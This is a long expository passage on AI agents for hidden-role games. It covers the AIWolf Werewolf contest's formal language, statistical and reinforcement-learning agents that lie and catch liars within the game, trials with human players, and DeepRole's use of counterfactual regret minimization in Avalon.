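The players then vote. If the vote is tied, they vote once more without further discussion and may again choose anyone. If that vote is also tied, the server picks one of the tied players at random. Next, the surviving werewolves confer if there is more than one, and the seer, the bodyguard and the werewolves make their choices for the night, knowing whom the vote removed. On the 2014 server, agents chose their votes, checks, protections and attacks in a single step, so a seer could waste a check on a player who was being voted out.

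The competition scores agents by win rate. An agent wins when its team wins, even if the other players eliminated it in the first vote. A single result is very noisy because four or fourteen other players also affect it. After 100 games, an agent that wins half the time has a standard error of about five percentage points. According to AIWolf, second and fourth place were less than two points apart in the 2023 final, which ran about 360,000 games to rank the teams, half with five players and half with fifteen. *人狼知能大会における自然言語処理部門の構想* (Kano and Inaba, 2017) dates an earlier final, which had 1,124,890 games, to 2016.

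### What a hundred games reveal about an opponent

The organisers group the games into sets of 100. Within a set, the same agents play each other repeatedly under the same names, but their roles change from game to game. The server reveals every role at the end of each game, and an agent may keep notes between games but loses them when the set ends.

An agent can therefore count how often each opponent claims to be the seer when it is the seer and when it is a werewolf. These frequencies are estimates of the difficult term in Bayes' rule, the probability that a player in a given role would act in a given way. The tree-search programs for The Resistance had to take this probability from their own search.

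Suppose a villager in a five-player game hears agent 4 claim to be the seer, and ignores everything else the players have said. Before the claim, agent 4 was equally likely to be the seer, the werewolf, the possessed player or the other villager. In earlier games, agent 4 always made this claim when it was the seer, half the time when it was the possessed player, a quarter of the time when it was the werewolf and never when it was a villager. The probability that the claim is true is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.57. If agent 4 had also always made the claim as the werewolf, the probability would be 0.4.

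The method works less well in the large game, where an agent is the seer in only about seven games out of 100, so most of the set is over before an opponent has seen much of how it plays that role. The method also measures the habits of one particular program, so an agent that catches a liar this way may have learned nothing about lying that would help against an unfamiliar program.

Finalists must hand over their source code and a description of their algorithm, and the organisers publish the code under an open licence, so teams can also study one another's agents between contests. Aydoğan and colleagues found that most of the 2019 finalists were modified copies of agents that had won the previous Japanese contest. Copying made it easier to enter a competent agent, but it also meant that many agents in the same game used similar strategies.

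### The sentences

The organisers built a language just for the game because, as Toriumi and colleagues wrote in 2014, making programs play in ordinary language still posed too many problems. A grant summary from the University of Electro-Communications describes this language, which the organisers call a protocol, as a first step towards an agent that can play with people.

Kajiwara, Toriumi and colleagues (2014) described a fairly ambitious forerunner of the competition's language in *Abstraction of Optimal Strategy in "Are you a Werewolf?" by Reinforcement Learning*. They turned phrases that players commonly use into formulas. To report that a check on player A had found a werewolf, a speaker would "declare" two facts joined by "and", with a degree of certainty attached, such as 100 per cent. The language also had words for giving reasons and making requests. In their simulations, however,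 they used only three kinds of talk: role claims, the seer's results and the medium's results.

The first public server was almost as sparse. Agents could claim a role, pass on what they knew and name a suspect, but they couldn't explain a complicated inference. The language then grew, and the 2023 rules allow 23 kinds of message. These are the ones that matter most, with the notation slightly simplified:

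| Sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|
| COMINGOUT Agent1 SEER | Agent 1 is the seer (normally said by agent 1) |
| DIVINED Agent2 HUMAN | I checked agent 2, and the result was "human" |
| IDENTIFIED Agent5 WEREWOLF | I am told that agent 5, whom we voted out, was a werewolf |
| ESTIMATE Agent3 WEREWOLF | I think agent 3 is a werewolf |
| VOTE Agent3 | I am going to vote for agent 3 |
| VOTED Agent3 | I voted for agent 3 |
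| REQUEST ANY (VOTE Agent3) | I ask everyone to vote for agent 3 |

Other sentences cover protecting and attacking players, and agreeing or disagreeing with an earlier message.

Version 3.6, which the 2019 league used, added operators that build longer sentences out of shorter ones. AND, OR, XOR ("exactly one of these") and NOT have their usual logical meanings. DAY attaches a date to a statement, INQUIRE turns it into a question, and BECAUSE joins a reason to a conclusion. An example from Aydoğan and colleagues combines three of them:

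BECAUSE (AND (NOT Agent3 VOTE Agent4) (COMINGOUT Agent4 WEREWOLF)) (VOTE Agent3)

In English: agent 4 was a werewolf and agent 3 didn't vote against it, so my vote goes to agent 3.

The 2019 finalists hardly used any of this. Their agents concentrated on guessing roles from what others sent, with little back and forth, and Aydoğan and colleagues describe the best of them as stuck in a "wait and detect" strategy. This was probably because giving reasons had no effect on agents that ignored them. As long as most entrants descended from agents written before BECAUSE existed, a team probably gained little by programming its agent to give reasons.

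### A short exchange, translated

The following messages are an invented example from the first day of talk in a five-player game. Agent 1 is the seer, agent 3 is the werewolf, agent 4 is the possessed player, and agents 2 and 5 are villagers. The seer has checked agent 2.

| Sender | Message | In English | Compared with the game record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | COMINGOUT Agent1 SEER | I am the seer. | True |
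| Agent 1 | DIVINED Agent2 HUMAN | I checked agent 2, who is human. | True |
| Agent 3 | COMINGOUT Agent3 SEER | I am the seer. | False |
| Agent 3 | DIVINED Agent1 WEREWOLF | I checked agent 1, who is a werewolf. | False: there was no check, and agent 1 is human |
| Agent 2 | REQUEST ANY (VOTE Agent3) | Everyone, please vote for agent 3. | Neither true nor false |
| Agent 4 | ESTIMATE Agent1 WEREWOLF | I think agent 1 is the werewolf. | The guess is wrong |
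| Agent 5 | BECAUSE (Agent3 DIVINED Agent1 WEREWOLF) (VOTE Agent1) | Agent 3 reports that agent 1 is a werewolf, so I will vote for agent 1. | Agent 3 did report this, and the vote will show whether agent 5 keeps its word |

If they all vote as these messages suggest, the seer leaves the game by three votes to two.

The werewolf could have drawn less attention by claiming to be the seer and reporting that agent 2 was human. Toriumi and colleagues point out that a werewolf posing as the seer knows who the werewolves are, so it can always give correct results and is hard to catch. The possessed player lacks that knowledge and may report the wrong species by accident. But if the others vote it out for this, the village still loses a human, which helps the werewolves.

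A false seer that reports a correct result is still lying, because it claims to have made a check that it did not make. To find such lies in a game record, a researcher has to compare each report with the actual checks as well as the roles.

### What researchers gained and what the players lost

A fixed set of sentences makes machine deception much easier to study, because a program can go through hundreds of thousands of games and mark every false role claim and every invented check without anyone having to interpret what a player meant. In 2023, a panel of judges assessed how well agents communicated in the natural-language division, while the protocol division was evaluated only on win rates, according to the organisers' AIWolf slides.

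Estimates can be scored as right or wrong, but the check cannot always show whether a player lied. Agent 4, the possessed player, may name agent 1 as an honest guess or to get a rival seer voted out, and the record would be the same in both cases. A mistaken villager would also send the same sentence. Only werewolves can be shown to have lied when they accuse a human of being a werewolf, because they know who all the other werewolves are.

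The language also removes much of what people use to persuade and judge one another. An agent can't sound nervous, evade a question with a vague answer or choose a flattering phrase. It can't say it is slightly suspicious, because ESTIMATE, unlike the 2014 forerunner, has no place for a degree of certainty. Kano and Inaba note that people often chat during a game and that other players sometimes draw conclusions from the chat. In games around a table, facial expressions, voices and gestures also matter.

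An agent could still choose which claims to make, when to make them and whom to accuse. Listeners had no wording or tone to go by, so they had to detect false claims from contradictions, votes and past behaviour.

### Whether the protocol contest still runs

The protocol contest has probably stopped. Kano and Inaba announced a natural-language division starting in 2017 and expected the protocol division to continue alongside it, which it did for several years. The latest protocol results seem to be from 2023. The organisers' AIWolfDial site still described both divisions in 2024, and its 2025 contest page mentioned that a protocol division existed. But *AIWolfDial 2025* (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), the report on that year's contest, gives results only for natural language, and the call for 2026, ACL's *International AIWolf Competition 2026 and AIWolfDial 2026 International Workshop*,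 announces only a natural-language track.

The formal language was still in some use in 2025, after its own contest had ended. Most of the eight entries that year relied on large language models, but Kano and colleagues describe one by Katsuki Ohto that used none. It reused a rule-based player from the 2017 protocol division and translated that player's formal sentences into English.

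## How AIWolf agents lied and caught liars

An AIWolf agent typically estimated the other players' roles from their claims and votes, then used the estimates to decide what to say and whom to vote for. Developers used machine learning mainly for these estimates, while the lies usually followed rules written by a programmer. In the 2019 international league, Aydoğan and colleagues counted five finalists that used machine learning to infer the other players' teams and nine that relied on hand-written scripts.

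### Two players claim to be the seer

A program can catch some lies by logic alone. It lists the role assignments that fit all the information it has received and removes any that a new event contradicts.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 both claim to be the seer in a five-player game. Agent 1 reports that agent 3 is human, and agent 2 reports that agent 3 is a werewolf. Agent 5, an ordinary villager, is trying to work out who is lying. The other four roles can be dealt to the other four players in 24 ways. If a real seer always reports truthfully and a villager never poses as the seer, eight of these deals fit the claims. The last column of the table shows what happens to each of the eight if the players vote out agent 3, the game continues, and the werewolf attacks agent 1 that night.

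| Seer | Werewolf | Possessed | Other villager | After the vote and the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Possible, but the werewolf's side has two of the three votes |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Possible, and agent 5 can win by voting for agent 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Possible, but the werewolf's side has two of the three votes |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Ruled out by the vote |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Ruled out by the attack |
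| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Ruled out by the attack |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Possible, and agent 5 can win by voting for agent 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Possible, and agent 5 can win by voting for agent 2 |

The vote exposes agent 2, because the game has only one werewolf and would have ended if agent 3 had been it. The attack then rules out agent 1 as the werewolf, but not as the possessed player. If agent 5 also assumes that a real seer always speaks up, only the first four assignments fit the claims before the vote, and the vote alone proves that agent 1 was the seer.

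Five assignments are left, and agent 2 is the werewolf in four of them, though they need not be equally likely. If agent 2 were the werewolf, it would have known that agent 3 was human and that its accusation would be exposed as false as soon as the vote failed to end the game. A possessed player would not have known this, so the accusation fits a possessed player rather better. Agent 5 should still vote for agent 2, because if agent 4 is the werewolf, agents 2 and 4 can outvote agent 5 anyway.

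Larger games leave more possibilities open. *Design of Agent in "Are you a Werewolf?" using Reinforcement Learning* (Kajiwara, Toriumi and Inaba, 2015) lists nine combinations of roles for the two claimants and the player they disagree about, in an eleven-player game with several werewolves. With one werewolf, there are five combinations. Experienced human players have rules of thumb for such situations. *Mining Theories of Estimating Werewolf Players from Werewolf Game Logs* (Bando, Go and colleagues) presents one extracted from records of human games, for when three players claim to be the seer.

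Udon, the agent that won the first CEDEC contest, did this bookkeeping for fifteen players. It listed all 5,460 ways of choosing three werewolves and a possessed player, and deleted those that new information ruled out. To rank the rest, it gave every player a suspicion score. It multiplied this score by a fixed factor each time the player did something that made them seem more or less likely to be a werewolf. It then multiplied together the scores of the four suspects in each combination and adjusted the result for how they had treated one another, for instance in votes. This is close to Bayes' rule, except that Udon's developer set the factors by hand.

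### Learning the signs of a werewolf

The contest logs contain everyone's true role, so researchers could replace such guesses with statistics. *Development of AI Wolf Agent using SVM to Detect Werewolves* (Kajiwara, Toriumi and colleagues, 2016) used a support vector machine. This method describes each player's behaviour as a list of numbers and looks for the boundary that separates known werewolves from known humans by the widest margin. The program then treats a new player as a werewolf if they fall on the werewolf side of the boundary.

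Neural networks followed, and one of them estimated roles better than support vector machines did, according to Tamai (2020) in *3者間人狼における他者の投票行動を考慮した戦略の検討*. An early network for the five-player game counted how many statements of most kinds a player had made, but not whom they were about. It therefore could not distinguish a player who had accused the same agent three times from one who had accused three different agents. Fukuda and Anada (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence for Deducing Roles of Players in the Werewolf Game*, added the missing information. Their network takes in whom each player voted for, which role each player claimed, the day and turn of the claim, and the content of all the statements.

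These estimators seem to have helped agents win. Takeda, the winner in 2019, used machine learning and won 60 per cent of its games overall and 68 per cent as a villager. A team from Yamagata University came second in the next international contest with a deep neural network trained on past games. The team's poster, *人狼知能における役職推定*, gives the network's accuracy as about 90 per cent for most roles. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the team counted, since a program that never called anybody the seer would still be correct for 14 of the 15 players. The agent's win rate as a villager, the highest of all the entrants, is better evidence because a villager has no private information and can only estimate the other players' roles.

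As the choice between agents 2 and 4 showed, voting well takes more than estimating roles. An agent also needs to know how the others will vote, because a vote for the right suspect achieves nothing if nobody joins in. Otsuki and Ebe trained a network to predict votes in *AIWolf Agent Using DNN to Predict Voting Behavior of Others* (2023). This research continued after the protocol contest ended. In *Vote Prediction of AI Werewolf Using a Transformer* (2026), Takahashi and Otsuki treat the formal messages that one player could see as an artificial language and use them to train the type of network that underlies today's language models.

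### What others could have believed

The estimators described so far view the game from the agent's own perspective. *Constructing a Human-Like Agent for the Werewolf Game Using a Psychological Model Based Multiple Perspectives* (Nakamura, Inaba and colleagues, 2016) added the other players' perspectives. Its agent has a "self model", which holds its own view of everyone's roles, and an "others model", which holds its estimate of how each other player sees them.

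The second model helps an agent evaluate accusations. Suppose agent 4 accuses agent 1. A third agent can check whether agent 1 has behaved like a werewolf, and also whether an honest player who had seen what agent 4 has seen would suspect agent 1. If such a player would not, the accusation is stronger evidence about agent 4 than about agent 1.

Nakamura and colleagues found that combining the perspectives raised the agent's win rate. However, as Eger and Martens (2019) point out in *A Study of AI Agent Commitment in One Night Ultimate Werewolf*, expert players had to supply the probabilities linking roles to actions. The agent's reasoning about what others believed therefore depended on human experts' ideas of how each role behaves.

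### Whether a werewolf should claim to be the seer

A werewolf can claim to be the seer, or it can claim no role and act like a villager. *Analysis of Strategies in Werewolf Game by Three Players* (Osawa and Satoh, 2016) studies this choice in the smallest possible game, with one villager, one werewolf and one seer. The players each make one statement at the same time, then vote. If the seer considers a draw as bad as a loss, its best strategy is to name the werewolf honestly, and the werewolf's best strategy is then to pose as the seer.

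The best strategy changes as players adapt to one another. In *進化シミュレーションを用いた３人人狼の分析* (2017), Osawa, Wang and Satoh simulated the evolution of strategies for the three-player game. Lying became dominant for a time, but they found no stable solution. Tamai found something similar in voting. When players repeatedly revised their predictions of one another's votes, the same strategies recurred at regular intervals. This is what one would expect if a false claim works only while listeners still trust such claims.

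Bi and Tanaka (2015) asked how well werewolves can do without lying about special roles. Earlier mathematical work had mostly left out the seer, or had assumed that players learn the role of anyone who leaves the game. Bi and Tanaka included both a seer and a bodyguard, and kept the usual rule that the roles of players who leave stay hidden. Under the strategy they studied, which they named the "stealth werewolf" in the version published in 2016, everyone on the werewolves' side behaves like an ordinary villager and never pretends to have a special role.

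To make the calculation manageable, they also required the seer to reveal its role on the first day and the bodyguard never to reveal its own. They computed near-optimal play for both sides with a form of counterfactual regret minimization, a method in which a program plays against itself and shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in the past. Within these restrictions, neither side could raise its win rate by more than about 0.3 percentage points by departing from the resulting strategy.

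With the usual number of werewolves, the village won more than half the time. Bi and Tanaka conclude that stealth is probably a poor strategy, because people regard a win rate near 50 per cent as fair and would probably not keep using that number if it put the werewolves at a disadvantage. The restrictions on the village strengthen the case, since a village with more options should do at least as well. However, Bi and Tanaka did not calculate how often werewolves would win if they lied, so their argument that lying is better depends on the assumption that ordinary games are roughly balanced.

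In *Research into a Werewolf Game AI*, Ito and Grimbergen (2017) searched records of human games for tactics that existing agents did not use, and gave two of them to werewolf agents. Deliberately drawing votes to themselves raised the agents' win rate by 5 per cent compared with existing werewolves. Posing as a villager made no difference, though the researchers thought it might still work if used more cleverly.

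Another human tactic failed badly. A werewolf poses as the seer and truthfully denounces a fellow werewolf. The village votes the partner out, the medium confirms that it was a werewolf, and the false seer now looks genuine. *人狼ゲームにおける人狼の役職推定を用いた身内切りの検討* (Akamine, 2021) describes an experiment in which a researcher named Goto made a werewolf do this on the first day of every game, against finalists from the 2017 contest. The werewolves' win rate fell by about 40 per cent. The tactic sacrifices one of the three werewolves, and it helps the others only if players trust a seer more after the medium confirms the result. The finalists may not have done so enough to make up for the loss.

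Werewolves also have to avoid working against one another. It doesn't help if three werewolves all claim to be the seer, and one werewolf's bold claim may hurt another who plans to stay hidden. Naruse and Shiramatsu (2016), in *A Tactics Selection Method of Werewolf Agents*, proposed that each werewolf guess which of six team tactics the others are following. Two of the six rely on a werewolf posing as the seer, one on the possessed player doing so, and another on everyone staying hidden.

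The agent raises or lowers the probability of each tactic as the others act. It then evaluates its options by simulating games under two tactics, the most likely one and the one that would do the most damage if that guess were wrong. Suppose a vote would win 60 per cent of simulated games if the others follow the expected tactic and 20 per cent if they follow the dangerous one. If the dangerous tactic has a probability of 0.25, the vote's expected win rate is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20, or 50 per cent. Naruse and Shiramatsu ran no experiments, so it is unknown whether this method would have helped.

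### Agents that learned what to claim

Kajiwara, Toriumi and Inaba let the agents find out for themselves when to lie. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of how well each action *a* turns out in each situation *s*. After every step it moves the estimate a little towards what actually happened:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

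Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next situation, and the maximum is the value of the best action available there. The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves, and γ determines how much future rewards count. The only reward came at the end of the game, 100 for a win and 0 for a loss.

At the start of a game, a werewolf or possessed player chose whether to pose as a villager, seer or medium. It also chose when to claim that role publicly, such as on a certain day, after a rival claimed it, or after being reported as a werewolf. Agents in every role learned what kind of player to vote for or use their abilities on. Because a player cannot be sure of the true situation during a game, an agent averaged the value of each action over the situations still possible, weighted by how often they occurred.

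In the researchers' earlier simulations, all the agents shared one set of estimates, so each learned to play only against copies of itself. In the new version, each agent had its own estimates. The researchers trained 55 agents in five groups of eleven, with a million games per group. After each round, they reset the least successful village side and the least successful werewolf side, and shuffled the agents. They did this three times. Then they put one trained agent among ten untrained ones, which acted at random.

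| Role of the trained agent | Its team's wins with no trained agent | With the old training | With the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seer | 36.2% | 50.5% | 48.9% |
| Medium | 36.2% | 52.6% | 50.5% |
| Bodyguard | 36.2% | 49.6% | 49.4% |
| Villager | 36.2% | 48.4% | 48.8% |
| Werewolf | 63.8% | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| Possessed | 63.8% | 69.3% | 66.7% |

Learning helped in every role, but training against varied opponents gave no clear advantage. Kajiwara and colleagues suggest this was because the agents could not represent who their opponents were, and so could not treat them differently. The two roles that most need deception gained least from learning, but this is weak evidence about the value of lying, because an opponent that acts at random does not draw conclusions from a false claim.

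*Werewolf Game Agent Using Q-learning and Estimation of Role* describes a later agent that learned to play only the werewolf, a role in which contest entrants had low win rates. In games of eleven and fifteen players, it did well against past contest agents, which are much harder opponents than random agents.

Wang and Kaneko (2018), in *Application of Deep Q Network in Werewolf Game Agents*, replaced the table of estimates with a neural network, which can generalize to new situations. The network had 393 neurons, more than any earlier network of its kind for Werewolf, and trained for 500,000 games. They divided the game into two problems, choosing targets and exchanging information, and applied learning only to the first. Their agent therefore learned whom to vote for and whom to use its abilities on, but not what to claim or when.

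It won more often than earlier Q-learning agents and some of the contest entrants, provided that it played against the same group it had trained with. This limits what the result shows about unfamiliar opponents. *An Agent for Werewolf Game using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fukuda and Anada, 2020) applied the same technique to conversation. The agent uses its role estimates and what others have said to it to choose the general direction of its reply.

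### How long to stick to a story

Eger and Martens (2018), in *Keeping the Story Straight*, built agents that planned their lies statement by statement. The agents played One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a faster variant of the game used in AIWolf, with one night, one discussion and one vote. The village wins if it votes out a werewolf. During the night some players can swap role cards, and everyone wins or loses with the card they hold at the end. A player who started as a werewolf may therefore have joined the village without knowing it, and may be defending a story that no longer serves a purpose.

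Each agent keeps a set of possible worlds, one for every arrangement of the cards and every secret action it considers possible. It also tracks which worlds the other players consider possible. A statement never eliminates a world, because the speaker may be lying. A world in which *f* of the statements so far would be lies gets the weight 1/(1 + *f*), so worlds with fewer lies count for more.

Suppose a listener considers eight worlds equally likely, and the speaker is a villager in two of them. When the speaker says "I am a villager", the listener halves the weight of the other six worlds, which raises its confidence in the claim from 0.25 to 0.4. Saying it a second time raises that confidence to 0.5, and a third time to 0.57. A typical werewolf therefore planned to claim to be a villager on every turn. If another player claimed to be the seer and to have seen the werewolf's card, the werewolf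 might switch to claiming to be the seer too. Repetition would presumably persuade human listeners less.

On each turn the agent searches for the series of statements that would bring the others closest to the beliefs it is trying to give them. It replaces its existing plan only if the new plan's score is more than α times the score the old one had when the agent adopted it. Eger and Martens call the agent capricious at α = 0, where it always takes the new plan, and fanatical at infinite α, where it never switches.

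Each setting was tested in 4,000 five-player games, with one design playing the werewolf and another playing the four villagers. When no cards could change hands, commitment made no difference. A planning werewolf won about 90 per cent of games against villagers who talked at random and about half against villagers who planned. A werewolf that talked at random won about 15 per cent against villagers who planned.

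Commitment mattered once one villager could swap the werewolf's card with another player's. A werewolf with α = 1 did significantly better than a capricious one against random talkers but significantly worse against capricious villagers. The best degree of commitment therefore depended on the opponents, and Eger and Martens suggest that an agent should adjust it during the game.

In a third setting, all four villagers had special roles that gave them far more information than the werewolf. The werewolf won about 4 per cent of games against capricious villagers and none against strongly committed ones. This was partly because it needed to be 70 per cent sure of its role before acting on it, so it kept playing as the werewolf after losing the card. Lowering the threshold to 50 per cent raised its win rate against fanatical villagers to 4 per cent. Lowering it further didn't produce more wins,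 and some werewolves became so unsure of their role that they revealed they were werewolves.

### Scripted lies and planned ones

The agents of Eger and Martens come closest to deceiving intentionally. They represented what the other players believed, predicted how each statement would change those beliefs, and chose their statements for that effect. Still, the designers set the agents' goals, including making others believe that a werewolf belongs to the village. Listeners in the simulations also updated their beliefs exactly as the speaker expected, which made deception easier, as it did for Whitehouse's spies.

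At the other extreme, a werewolf with a fixed rule to claim to be the seer on the first day would do so even if no one were listening. The Q-learning agents fall in between. They learned which false role to claim, and when, from the choices that won games. But they did not represent listeners' beliefs, so they deceived only in the functional sense, and only if their claims won games by misleading someone. The win rates do not separate the effect of misleading claims from that of better voting.

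A planned lie can look exactly like a scripted one. A werewolf agent that says "I am a villager" seven times may have searched a hundred positions before choosing that claim, or it may be running one line of code.

### Trials with people

An agent's success against other entrants, many of them closely related programs, is weak evidence that it would succeed against people. Goto's experiment shows that a tactic from human games can be disastrous among programs, and a lie that works on programs could also fail with people. The direct evidence on how agents do against people comes from a few small trials.

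In *An analysis of influences of deception and agreement by agents* (Takata, Sugihara and Gofuku, 2015), seven men in their twenties played four eight-player games with an agent that was always one of the two werewolves. The players communicated by filling in nine sentence templates, and the men did not know that one player was a program. An eighth man pretended to play so that the number of people matched the number of players.

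In the first and third games, the agent had a 10 per cent chance of claiming to be the seer or the medium each time its turn came. In the second and fourth, it made no such claims but often agreed with other players, for instance when someone accused a villager. The village players rated how much they had suspected each player, from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 4.37 in the games where it made false claims and 3.42 in the games where it agreed with others. Its human partners, also werewolves, averaged about 2.67.

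Takata and colleagues think the false claims failed because the agent had no way to persuade anyone. When a real seer appears, a fake seer has to seem more genuine than the real one, and this agent could only announce a role. It also said nothing on the first day, when people talked a good deal, and several players gave its silence as a reason for suspecting it. The agreeable agent's scores varied from 2.83 in one game to 4.00 in the other, so four games with one group are not enough to show that agreeing is safer than lying.

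Players who suspected the agent of being a werewolf did not necessarily recognise it as a program. After the last game, the researchers revealed that one player had been an agent and asked everyone to identify it in the third and fourth games. Only one of the 14 guesses was right, whereas random guessing would have produced about two. The fixed sentences hid much of what might have given the agent away, and the other players had voted it out early in both games.

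In 2019, Eger and Martens tested their planning agents on a larger group of 71 people, who each finished at least one online game of One Night Ultimate Werewolf with four agents, again using fixed sentences. The agents could now answer questions if it suited their plans. The researchers compared capricious and fanatical agents with a balanced kind that changed its plan only for a better one, and asked people what they thought of them. They did not report how often the agents won.

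No kind of agent got significantly better ratings on average, but the spread of the answers differed. People tended to believe either all of a fanatical agent's statements or none of them, whereas the balanced agent more often convinced them of some. A story fixed in advance makes sense until another player contradicts it, and a fanatical agent cannot repair it. Some players complained in written comments that the agents, most often the fanatical ones, ignored their questions. Others could not understand the agents' votes, which were based on beliefs the agents had never fully explained.

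## How DeepRole plays Avalon

DeepRole plays five-player Avalon without sending or reading messages. Serrino and colleagues built it from methods developed for poker. It mainly uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the self-play method behind Bi and Tanaka's analysis of Werewolf. Neural networks shorten the calculation by estimating who will win from positions later in the game. The poker program DeepStack, described in *DeepStack* (2017), had already combined CFR with neural networks. Serrino and colleagues made several changes to the method to handle Avalon's secret mission cards and unknown teammates, and the changed method no longer has its main mathematical guarantee.

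### Regret matching

CFR is built on regret matching, a rule Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. After each round, a player works out how much more she would have earned with each of the other actions if everyone else had acted as they did. That difference is her regret for the action. She adds up her regrets for each action over all rounds so far. In the next round she picks among the actions with positive totals, each with a probability proportional to its total. If no total is positive, she chooses at random.

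*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates the rule with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. In the first round, the player shows rock, her opponent shows paper, and she loses a dollar. Paper would have tied, so her regret for not playing it is 1. Scissors would have won a dollar instead of losing one, so her regret for not playing it is 2. In the second round, she happens to play scissors and loses to rock.

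| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability in round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

An opponent who knew the rule could do the same calculation and exploit her current preference for paper. Programs therefore use regret matching in simulated games against themselves and keep the average of their strategies from all rounds. The current strategy can change a lot from one round to the next, but the average settles, approaching one third for each action in rock-paper-scissors.

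### From one choice to a whole game

A strategy for a long game has to cover every information set, and the number of complete strategies is far too large to keep a regret total for each. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that a program can apply regret matching at each information set separately. To do so, it needs a local measure of how well an action turns out, the counterfactual value:

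CFV*ᵢ*(σ, *I*) = Σ *uᵢ*(*z*) × π₋*ᵢ*(*I*, *z*) × π(*I* → *z*)

Here σ is everyone's current strategy, *I* is an information set of player *i*, and the sum runs over every ending *z* that the game can reach from *I*. Player *i*'s payoff at *z* is *uᵢ*(*z*). The next factor is the probability that chance and the other players bring the game to the point in *I* that leads to *z*, and the last is the probability that play then continues to *z*.

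The formula leaves out player *i*'s own probability of reaching *I*, as though the player had been trying to get there. If that probability were included, a spy who rarely volunteered for missions would barely learn what to do on one.

The regret for an action is its counterfactual value minus the counterfactual value of the current strategy at the same information set. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at each information set. Their bound on this overall regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

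DeepRole uses a faster variant, CFR+, which resets a regret total to zero whenever it becomes negative. In the original version, an action with a total of −50 has to make up all 50 points before the program tries it again. In CFR+, the program tries the action again as soon as that action does better than the current strategy. DeepRole also gives later iterations more weight in the average and leaves out the earliest ones.

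### Why the guarantee stops at two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret leads to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. To prove this, suppose the players have played many rounds, and neither could have gained more than ε per round by sticking to a single strategy. Let *v* be player 1's average payoff.

Any fixed strategy for player 1 earns the same against player 2's average strategy as it would have earned, on average, against the strategies player 2 actually used. So no strategy earns player 1 more than *v* + ε against player 2's average strategy. Player 2's payoffs are player 1's with the sign reversed, so the same argument shows that player 1's average strategy earns at least *v* − ε whatever player 2 does. If both players use their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching.

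Replacing a sequence of strategies by its average works because there is only one opponent. With several other players, their strategies may have changed together, and averaging each one separately loses that correlation. For example, suppose two allies each choose *a* or *b*, and both earn 2 if they match on *a*, 1 if they match on *b*, and nothing otherwise. In training they both chose *a* in half the rounds and both chose *b* in the rest, so they earned 1.5 on average. Always choosing *a* would have earned one of them 1, and always choosing *b* would have earned 0.5, so neither has any regret. But if each ally independently follows their average strategy, which is to choose *a* half the time, they earn only 0.75. Either could raise that to 1 by always choosing *a*, so the averages are not an equilibrium.

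With more than two players, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Recent algorithms have the same limit. For example, the algorithm in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) speeds up learning by keeping each player's total regret below a constant however long training lasts, but the players still reach a coarse correlated equilibrium.

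Even a true equilibrium would offer less protection than it does in two-player poker. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give the example of two players who earn a point if they choose the same action. Each trained by playing with copies of itself, and one learned to choose *a* while the other learned *b*. Both always earned the point in training, but they earn nothing when paired with each other. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a similar problem in a three-player poker game with four cards. When the players drew their strategies from different equilibria, one player's expected loss could rise by half.

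MIT News' *Bot can beat humans in multiplayer hidden-role games* describes CFR as arriving at a strategy that at worst ties against any opponent. That guarantee holds for two-player zero-sum games but doesn't carry over to Avalon. Treating each Avalon team as one player would not restore it for the game as people play it, because a single player in charge of the Resistance would know all three members' roles, which would decide the game before the first mission.

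CFR was still worth trying. Programs that used it had won three-player poker contests, and Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, proved that under certain conditions CFR learns to avoid actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what sensible opponents do. That guarantee is modest, because, as *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out, very few actions in many large games are bad in this sense. Experiments were therefore needed to find out whether CFR would produce good Avalon strategies.

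### A tree of what everyone can see

CFR runs faster if the program follows the public events of a game and updates many information sets at once. At each public event, it keeps a list of numbers for every player, one for each thing that player might privately know. An Avalon player has 15 possibilities at the start:

- an ordinary Resistance member, who knows nothing else (1)
- Merlin, who sees one of six possible pairs of spies (6)
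- an ordinary spy, who knows which of the other four players is the Assassin (4)
- the Assassin, who knows which of the other four is the other spy (4)

One pass through the tree therefore computes what each player would do as Merlin, as a spy and as an ordinary Resistance member, whatever role DeepRole itself holds.

Poker programs build this tree out of actions, which are all public after the deal. Mission cards are secret, so Serrino and colleagues build it from observations instead. These include proposals, the five open votes and the number of sabotage cards. After a mission, the tree has one branch for each possible number of sabotage cards, regardless of who played them.

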